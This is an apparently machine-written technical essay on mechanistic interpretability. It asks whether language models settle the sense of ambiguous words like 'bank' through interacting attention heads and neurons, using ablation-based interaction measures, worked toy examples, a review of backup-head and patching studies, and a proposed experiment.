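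Some jumps may be real, though. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scores on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once a model's training loss fell below a certain level, and two continuous scores showed the same turning point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition from different random seeds. The models' results formed separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so a pass mark wasn't the only cause of the clustering. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds when the prompt and test items change and if a study of the mechanism supports it.

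The jump in disambiguation during Pythia's training is better evidence of abruptness than the Word-in-Context result, because $R^2$ is a continuous score. But even a real jump wouldn't show that several parts of the network were responsible. Ferrando and colleagues review studies of grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises almost perfectly on a simple task late in training. One explanation is that a sparse, generalising circuit replaces a denser part of the network that doesn't generalise. A dedicated disambiguation circuit could therefore appear just as abruptly as a distributed ability.

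### Abilities that no part has alone

Ferrando and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviour that several components produce together. Their main illustration is the circuit in GPT-2 Small that fills in a missing name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others carry this information to the last position. There it changes the queries of the heads that copy names, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". The name-copying heads would be less likely to favour "Mary" without this information, and the heads that supply the information don't copy the name.

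So a behaviour can be emergent in this sense and still be the function of one circuit. If disambiguation needed five heads and a dozen neurons, this alone wouldn't count against a disambiguation circuit. To support the claim, an experimenter would have to show that each part fails alone and that the parts succeed together.

Parts can also produce a new ability by adding their outputs. For the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", Ferrando and colleagues describe an additive mechanism that other researchers have proposed. Some heads promote words connected with James, whatever the question. Others promote sports, whoever the person is, and a few depend on both the person and the mention of sport. A similar mechanism could make a model continue "the river bank" correctly. In an invented example, "bank" adds 2 to the logits of "loan" and "mud", while "river" adds 2 to the logits of "mud"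 and "fish". "Mud" then has the highest logit, 4, although neither word alone would have put it ahead. No component has to combine "river" with "bank", and nothing in the state at "bank" has to represent a riverside.

Some philosophers set a stricter standard. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, starts from the idea that emergent phenomena arise from underlying processes yet are somehow autonomous from them. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its eight neighbours. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether a certain five-cell pattern would grow forever was to run the game.

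The made-up network described earlier doesn't seem to meet this standard, because a short formula gives its result. If $c$ is what the cue head adds to the river coordinate and $n$ is what the head on "the" (the noun head) adds to the noun coordinate, the lead of the river sense over the finance sense is

$$-0.6 + c + 2\max(0,\; c + n - 1.1).$$

A trained transformer is harder to judge because running it layer by layer is a simulation, but a good description of a circuit might provide a shortcut. Bedau's definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found it. If researchers discovered a simple disambiguation circuit that predicted a model's choices, they would show that the ability had never been weakly emergent. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that weak emergence requires both the lack of a shortcut and a compressed description of the large-scale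 states.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also require a compressed description. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if a few summary variables predict it without the details underneath, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. They also point out that a sudden improvement isn't necessarily emergent, since a program may work only once its last piece is in place.

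For "bank", the summary variable might be a single number for how strongly the state favours the river sense over the money sense. It would have to predict how the model treats "bank" in new sentences, whichever heads supplied the cue. If "river" and "kayak" produced the same number but the model treated "bank" differently in the two cases, one would still need to know which heads had supplied the cue.

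Krakauer and colleagues are also wary of calling an ability emergent if extensive training has in effect programmed it. They therefore want evidence from inside the network, and they discuss a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compact representation of the board in the model's internal states, but a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics". The same doubt could arise about word senses, because a probe might recover the sense of "bank" from a state produced by many separate rules about neighbouring words.

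### Measuring a joint effect

Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997, online since 2022), analyses emergence as the failure of a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. One can turn a version of this idea into a measurement. Take two components, A and B, and let $Y$ be the model's preference for the right sense. An experimenter measures $Y$ with both components intact, with each one ablated in turn, and with both ablated. The interaction is

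$$I = Y(\text{both}) - Y(\text{A only}) - Y(\text{B only}) + Y(\text{neither}).$$

$I$ is positive when both components are needed, negative when either one suffices, and zero when their effects add up. Circuit researchers compare these cases to AND, OR and ADDER gates. The formula for $I$ has the same form as the interaction term in Ait Hou and Hwa's study of neurons, but here the four values come from removing parts of the network.

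The table applies it to the two heads of the made-up network in "the river bank".

| Heads at work | River coordinate before the neuron | Noun coordinate | Neuron's activation | River lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Cue head only | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Noun head only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

$$I = 1.6 - 0.2 - (-0.6) + (-0.6) = 1.4$$

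The cue head and the noun head together raise the lead by 2.2. Alone, the cue head raises it by 0.8 and the noun head has no effect, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 1.4, or about 64% of the total. Reporting this share is more informative than giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the disambiguation is emergent.

As in the two-layer toy model, the sum of the losses from single ablations counts the interaction twice. Removing the noun head causes a loss of 1.4 and removing the cue head a loss of 2.2, which add up to 3.6. Removing both causes a loss of only 2.2, so the excess is again 1.4.

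In "the savings bank", the finance lead is 1.4 with the cue head and 0.6 without it, whether or not the noun head is active, so the interaction is zero. The same two heads interact for one sense of "bank" but not the other, so averaging over both senses would give a figure that describes neither.

The heads also interact only because of the neuron. With the neuron removed, the river lead is 0.2 whenever the cue head is active and −0.6 whenever it isn't, so $I$ falls to zero. An interaction between two heads may come from another component that reads both heads' outputs.

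Removing heads one at a time can miss a negative interaction. Suppose two heads both copy the cue, and the right sense leads by 2 if at least one of them is intact but trails by 1 if both are removed. Then $I = 2 - 2 - 2 + (-1) = -3$, although removing either head alone would not change the lead. If redundancy explains why ablating heads had so little effect in the larger Pythia model, the redundant heads should show a negative interaction.

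### Why none of the claims implies the others

If both heads in the made-up network gain strength gradually during training, the river lead rises slowly at first. At about 61% of full strength, the neuron begins to respond, and the lead then rises more than five times as fast. The lead never jumps, so interaction doesn't have to produce an abrupt change. An accuracy score would still jump from 0 to 1 at about 64% of full strength, where the river sense overtakes the finance sense.

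Abruptness doesn't imply interaction either. A single head could learn to copy the cue within a few hundred training steps and settle the sense on its own. To support a claim of abruptness, researchers need closely spaced checkpoints or model sizes and a continuous score. These measurements can't show how many components are responsible, because none of them involves removing a component.

Two components can also produce an ability that neither has alone, even if they don't interact. If the right sense starts 3 logits behind the wrong one and each component raises the right sense by 2, it wins only with both components, but their effects add up exactly. By contrast, the two redundant heads interact strongly, yet either can disambiguate the word alone.

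### The result depends on the scale

Whether two effects add up depends on the units of $Y$. Suppose the right sense starts 4 logits behind and two components each add 2. Its lead is −4 with neither component, −2 with one and 0 with both, so $I$ is zero in logits. Its probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of about 0.28. The table shows the same two contributions from three different starting points.

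| Lead with neither component | Probability with neither, one and both | $I$ in logits | $I$ in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 |

On the probability scale, the same two components seem to depend on each other in the first row and to be redundant in the last. This happens because a change of 2 logits moves a probability near one half much more than one near 0 or 1. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a similar objection to claims of sudden abilities, arguing that a curved or stepped scale can create a pattern that disappears on a more linear one.

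The made-up network shows that a single scale can mislead. If its river lead is a difference in logits, the probabilities of the river sense are 0.83 with both heads, 0.55 with the cue head only, and 0.35 in the other two cases. The interaction is again about 0.28, so an experimenter who looked only at this number couldn't distinguish this network from the additive one in the first row of the table. On an accuracy scale, the interaction would be zero and the noun head would seem to contribute nothing, because the cue head alone already puts the river sense slightly ahead.

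Some interactions don't depend on the scale in this way. The noun head has no effect without the cue head, so the values for "noun head only" and "neither" are equal and cancel out on any scale, leaving the difference between both heads and the cue head alone. This difference is positive on every scale that gives a larger value to a larger lead. No such change of units can make this network additive, whereas switching to logits makes the network in the table additive. The four measurements are therefore more informative than $I$ alone. In a real experiment, though, it may be hard to tell an effect of zero from a small one.

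Logits are a reasonable default for studying mechanisms. Each component adds its own term to the logits, so two components that write to the final state independently will have additive effects on them, apart from the rescaling that real models apply. Probabilities are closer to what a user of the model would notice. It is safest to choose the scale before seeing the results and to report the four values so that others can convert them.

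The measured interaction also depends on which rival is used for the comparison. In the example with "mud", the lead over "loan" is 2 with both words' contributions, 0 with only "bank", 2 with only "river" and 0 with neither, so there's no interaction. But the lead over whichever rival is strongest is 2 with both and 0 in every other case, which gives an interaction of 2. Both figures are in logits and come from the same additive mechanism.

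### Is every distributed computation emergent?

If almost any two connected components interact, nearly every computation in a neural network would count as emergent, and the word wouldn't separate one kind of computation from another. In discussing a version of this objection, Bedau accepts that even a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent from its molecules by his definition. He says weak emergence is the norm and leaves researchers to pick out the interesting cases. That doesn't help much with "bank", where the aim is to find out whether an ability comes from a dedicated circuit.

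The interaction also disappears if we treat the noun head, the cue head and the neuron as a single component, the river-bank circuit. This component raises the river lead from −0.6 to 1.6 and has nothing left to interact with, although the network hasn't changed. No obvious rule forbids this grouping, because, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, neural networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components, such as neurons and attention heads.

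These objections show that the number of parts can't settle whether disambiguation is emergent. The claim that it is still has content if researchers have established each part's function independently and then measured the parts' joint effect. For the made-up network, they would first have to study the heads on text without ambiguous words. They might find that the noun head also marks "path" in "the garden path", and that the cue head also copies information from "garden". The river sense of "bank" would then result from parts that serve many other purposes, and $I$ would measure how much of it depends on their combination.

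Removing parts of the model should cause different errors under this account than under a dedicated circuit, even if the three parts are counted as one component. If the parts are general-purpose, removing the noun head should impair the model's grammar after ordinary nouns, and removing the cue head should weaken the effect of "garden" on "path". If the parts form a circuit for ambiguous words, removing any of them should mostly affect how the model handles words like "bank" and "bat".

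General-purpose parts are quite plausible, since Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that the same components can belong to several circuits. But the description of each part has to be specific enough to test. "Adds context" would fit almost any result. If a head is instead described as copying from the nearest modifier, it should do little when the cue is a verb. Rivière and Trott's tests with inserted phrases and other word classes help make such descriptions precise, but separating general-purpose parts from a disambiguation circuit would require a comparison with unambiguous nouns, which they left out.

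## How can experiments show that circuits interact?

The four measurements behind an interaction are hard to interpret because removing a component changes the input to later components, which may then produce different outputs. The measured loss therefore combines the missing component's contribution with the effect of these later changes.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example is the circuit described earlier that fills in the missing "Mary" in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They call the three main heads that copy the right name "name movers". They also found backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are removed. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

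Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how strongly backup heads compensate for missing name movers. On their prompts, GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers lowers this lead only to 2.29, which understates their importance. Removing them together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The backups contribute 0.57 to the lead in the intact model and 1.68 once the name movers are gone. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

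MLP layers may behave similarly. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but couldn't do the task at all without every MLP layer after the first. (Removing eleven of a model's twelve MLP layers may of course damage much more than this one ability.)

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any method that scores heads one by one in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar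 depth, the figure was 40%. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

A backup can also hide an interaction between two other components. Suppose the made-up "bank" network has a third head, which sits just before the neuron and copies the cue only if the cue head hasn't. These are the leads of the river sense in "the river bank":

| Heads removed | Backup free to respond | Backup held at its normal output of zero |
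|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Noun head | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cue head | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Both | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1.4 |

When the backup can respond, the cue head seems useless and the measured interaction is zero, even though the neuron still needs both a cue and a noun.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can test a component in two directions. Noising puts the component's output from a run on altered text into a normal run. If the result gets worse, the model needed that component. Denoising puts the component's output from a normal run into a run on the altered text. If the result gets better, the component can help even though the rest of the run still uses the altered text.

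*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses AND, OR and ADDER gates to explain why the two tests can disagree. The table follows the paper's toy model, in which two heads feed a third component and removing a head means setting that head's output to zero.

| Gate | Output with both heads | Output with the first head only | Output with the second head only | Effect of noising the first head | Effect of denoising the first head |
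|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Noising therefore finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but can miss those of OR gates. Denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss those of AND gates. Chen and colleagues search for a circuit with both methods and classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

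Real components needn't fit one of these types. In the made-up network without the backup, the noun head has a noising effect of 1.4 and a denoising effect of zero, like an input to an AND gate. The cue head has effects of 2.2 and 0.8, a mixture of AND and ADDER. For both heads, the noising effect exceeds the denoising effect by 1.4, which is the interaction $I$. Comparing noising and denoising can therefore measure an interaction as well as sort connections.

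Chen and colleagues checked their classification on the name task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections to the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

They then looked up what each head does in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input both from heads that detect a repeated name and from heads that copy information about the previous word. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads back one another up. The ADDER gates often combined outputs from early and late layers, and contributed the most to the model's output.

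If this pattern held for "bank", a noun head and a cue head would tend to form an AND gate, while several heads that copy "river" would tend to form an OR gate. But Chen and colleagues linked gates to functions only on the name task, using circuits from a single search method. The sorting also assumes that the noising and denoising circuits should contain the same number of connections. If one circuit is larger than it should be, the sorting puts some ADDER connections in the wrong class.

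### Why the altered text matters

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a noising score for one component always includes its interaction with the rest of the model. One name mover head in GPT-2 Small had an effect of 2.58 under denoising, which ranked it first among all 144 heads, but only 0.29 under noising, which ranked it twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with denoising effects near zero, because their output helps only if later heads use it.

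The difference between the two rankings depends on the altered text. The correlation between them was 0.51 when the altered sentences contained three unrelated names and 0.92 when they only swapped the two names. The second correlation was higher because the swapped sentence still contains a repeated name. The heads that detect repetition therefore do the same thing in the original and altered sentences, so exchanging their outputs reveals little.

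The same problem would arise if an experimenter replaced activations from "the river bank" with those from "the savings bank", which differs only in the cue. "Bank" is a noun in both, so the noun head in the made-up network writes 1.0 either way. Swapping its output would change nothing, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the river sense doesn't depend on that head. The altered texts have to vary every property whose role the experiment is meant to test.

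### Faithful circuits can be incomplete

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit is left working. It doesn't show whether the circuit includes all the components that support the behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that a circuit can be fully faithful with only one input from each OR gate, since one active input is enough to turn the gate on. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore leave out the other inputs, which serve as backups.

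Tests of completeness address this gap, though researchers run them in different ways. Chen and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and measure how much the behaviour degrades. By this test, circuits from their combined search were more complete than circuits of the same size from noising alone, although they were about equally faithful. Wang and colleagues instead remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, then compare the responses. Gong and colleagues used this second test on a circuit without its backups. When they removed the name movers from both, the circuit's response differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced this difference to 0.24, while with eight random heads it was about 0.50.

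Even removing every head isn't a simple reference point. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that removing the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit works but push towards the wrong name when it doesn't, so both the size and the sign of their contribution depend on the circuit.

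### Stopping other heads from compensating

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) deals with compensation by holding later components fixed, an idea from philosophical work on causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, so comparing what happens with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws.

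In a language model, the equivalent is to noise one group of heads while holding some later heads at their normal-run outputs. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, ordinary noising had an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. When later heads were held fixed so that they couldn't compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

The backups' score of 0.60 suggests that some of them already contribute in the intact model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* supports this. Of the four backups that behave most like name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another head lowered the lead by 0.36 in the intact model but added 0.24 once the name movers were removed. The term "backup" covers both heads that work alongside the name movers and heads that help only when the name movers are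 missing.

Holding later components fixed can also hide a real effect. If an experimenter removed the noun head of the made-up network but kept the neuron at its normal activation of 0.7, the river lead would stay at 1.6, since the noun head acts only through the neuron. The interaction would disappear too. An experimenter should therefore hold the backups fixed but allow changes in the components that normally pass on the effect.

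This may be partly why holding later heads fixed didn't always help in *Slaying the Hydra*. Fixing all of them lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. The paper offers no firm explanation for the difference between models.

### Searching over sets of heads

Researchers can use the method in *Slaying the Hydra* without knowing in advance which heads are backups. Each head has a score that determines how likely the search is to select it. The search repeatedly draws sets of heads, noises each whole set and measures the loss, then raises the scores of heads that tend to belong to damaging sets. The sets shrink during the search, for example from 20 heads to 1 in GPT-2 Small. A large set can contain both a main head and its backup, and removing both reveals an effect that removing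 only one doesn't. The smaller sets then help rank the heads from the larger ones.

Besides faithfulness, the paper tests whether each circuit is necessary and specific. Necessity, which the paper calls "kill", compares the loss from noising the circuit with the loss from noising every head. If $Y$ is the lead of the right answer, then

$$\text{kill} = \frac{Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{circuit noised})}{Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{all heads noised})}.$$

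A high score could also come from heads that the model needs for almost everything. Specificity ("net") therefore subtracts the average damage that noising the same heads does to other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \text{average over other tasks } j \text{ of } \max(0, \text{kill}_j).$$

On Qwen3-1.7B, a simpler method based on gradients found heads that were about as necessary as those found by any other method on four of five tasks. But its specificity was negative on three tasks, partly because it often chose the same heads for different tasks. Similarly, a head that the model needs for all nouns would be necessary for disambiguating "bank" but not specific to it.

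The five tasks, none of which concerns word senses, are completing the name, making a verb agree with its subject, adding two-digit numbers, repeating a sequence of random words, and remembering which object is in which box.

The improvement over noising one head at a time was modest. The table gives average scores over three models and five tasks, with more weight on small circuits.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
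|---|---|---|---|
| Search over sets, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Search over sets, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The paper chose the best settings by their scores on these same tasks, which gives those settings an advantage. With one setting per model, the search was hardly better on average than testing heads one at a time. Single-head tests can give a very wrong result for a particular head and still produce a reasonable circuit overall.

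### Has anyone measured this for word senses?

Two arXiv searches found no study from 2025 onwards that measured how model components interact to distinguish word senses. The search topics were circuits for word senses and attribution graphs for ambiguous words. The searches didn't cover the rest of the web or online forums, so such a study may still exist.

Rivière and Trott came closest to testing whether circuits interact. They disabled heads (3,1) and (3,2) of their smaller Pythia model both separately and together, which gives the four values needed to calculate an interaction between them. But both heads attend to the cue, so the result wouldn't show whether a grammatical head interacts with a cue head. Minegishi and colleagues also look for circuits that handle ambiguous words, but they compare the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately, which can't show whether one depends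 on the other.

The usual attribution graphs can't measure an interaction, although they draw the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the method replaces each MLP layer with a set of learned features and freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling and the other non-linear steps at their values for one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies language models, freezes the attention patterns in the same way. When every non-linear step is frozen, all contributions are additive by construction.

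In the made-up network, such a graph for "the river bank" would treat the neuron as permanently switched on. It would attribute 2.4 to the cue head, 2.0 to the noun head and −2.8 to a constant, which add up to the correct lead of 1.6. But removing the noun head lowers the lead by only 1.4, because the neuron's activation can't fall below zero. Without the cue head, the noun head contributes nothing. A graph could still suggest which features to test, but measuring their interaction would require removing them from the working model, separately and together.

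### A test for "bank"

The methods above suggest a test that nobody seems to have run on word senses. It would use balanced pairs of sentences with the cue before the noun, such as "the river bank" and "the savings bank", with several cues for each sense and several other ambiguous nouns. The score would measure how strongly the model favors words that fit the right sense over words that fit the wrong one, such as "eroded" over "lends" after "the river bank". It would cover only the word directly after "bank", which the model predicts at the position of "bank" itself, so no later position could draw on the cue separately.

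The experimenter would first look for two groups of heads, using different words for each. To find a noun group, the experimenter could use words like "work", which mean almost the same as a noun and as a verb. To find a cue group, the experimenter could use unambiguous nouns, as in "the wooden table" and "the glass table", and look for heads that carry information from "wooden" or "glass" to "table". Each search would use both noising and denoising. The experimenter would have to finalize both lists of heads before trying "bank", to avoid the circularity that probably inflated some of Ait Hou and Hwa's results. If the two lists were nearly the same, the planned test would be impossible, but the overlap would be evidence against separate parts for grammar and meaning.

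The experimenter then runs the model four ways: intact, without the noun group, without the cue group, and without both. To remove the noun group, the experimenter could replace its output with its average over equal numbers of noun and verb sentences. This removes the information about word class without indicating a verb. Indicating a verb would itself rule out the ordinary river sense. For the cue group, the average would cover cues for both senses equally.

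The experimenter would also need to find backup heads by removing each group on the same separate words and seeing which other heads become more important, as Gong and colleagues did. During the four runs, the experimenter would hold these backups at their outputs from the intact run on the same sentence, while letting the MLP layers and all other heads respond. Repeating the runs with the backups free to respond would show how much they normally compensate. This comparison is especially important for larger models, because compensation could help explain why removing heads from Pythia-410M had a weak effect.

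Unambiguous nouns are the most important control. The experimenter would remove the same groups while the model processes phrases such as "the river path", using nouns about as common as the ambiguous ones, and measure how much of the cue's normal effect on the next word remains. A grammar task, such as subject–verb agreement, would show whether the removals damage the model more generally.

The test also needs random heads for comparison. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a suitable design, which intervenes on the same number of heads from outside the circuit at the same positions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows why this control is necessary. In 76 cases, a suggested answer in the prompt had changed a model's choice. Patching three selected heads reversed 17 of these changes, but patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10. For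 "bank", the random heads should also disturb the model's output about as much as the chosen groups do, as in the matched sets that Gong and colleagues used.

Finally, the experimenter would report all four values in logits and in probabilities, separately for each sense.

### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the backups stay fixed and that random heads don't produce the same result.

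| Result for "bank" and similar words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Positive interaction, with similar losses for unambiguous nouns | General-purpose parts settle the sense together |
| Positive interaction, with little loss for unambiguous nouns | A dedicated circuit contains parts that need each other |
| No interaction in logits, but a loss from each group | The groups contribute independently |
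| Negative interaction | Each group can partly replace the other |
| No loss even without both groups | The model uses other components, or the experimenter missed some backups |

We can't distinguish the first two explanations from a positive interaction alone, so we would also need the losses for unambiguous nouns to tell them apart. If those losses were clearly smaller than the losses for "bank" but still substantial, the answer would be a matter of degree.

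An interaction that appeared in probabilities but not in logits would probably come from the measurement scale. If an interaction appeared only while the backup heads were fixed, the intact model would still combine the two kinds of evidence, but it would have another route for at least one of them. Earlier experiments that let the backup heads respond would then also have underestimated the contribution of the heads they removed.

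Finding no loss would be the hardest result to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* warns that interactions are easy to interpret in the name circuit because its heads fall into groups with distinct functions, and that we can't assume this for other tasks. If hundreds of heads each carried a little information about "river", removing any small group would have little effect, and the test could miss the distributed mechanism. The experimenter could then remove larger and larger groups until the model lost the sense, but each step would make it harder to tell a loss of disambiguation from general damage.
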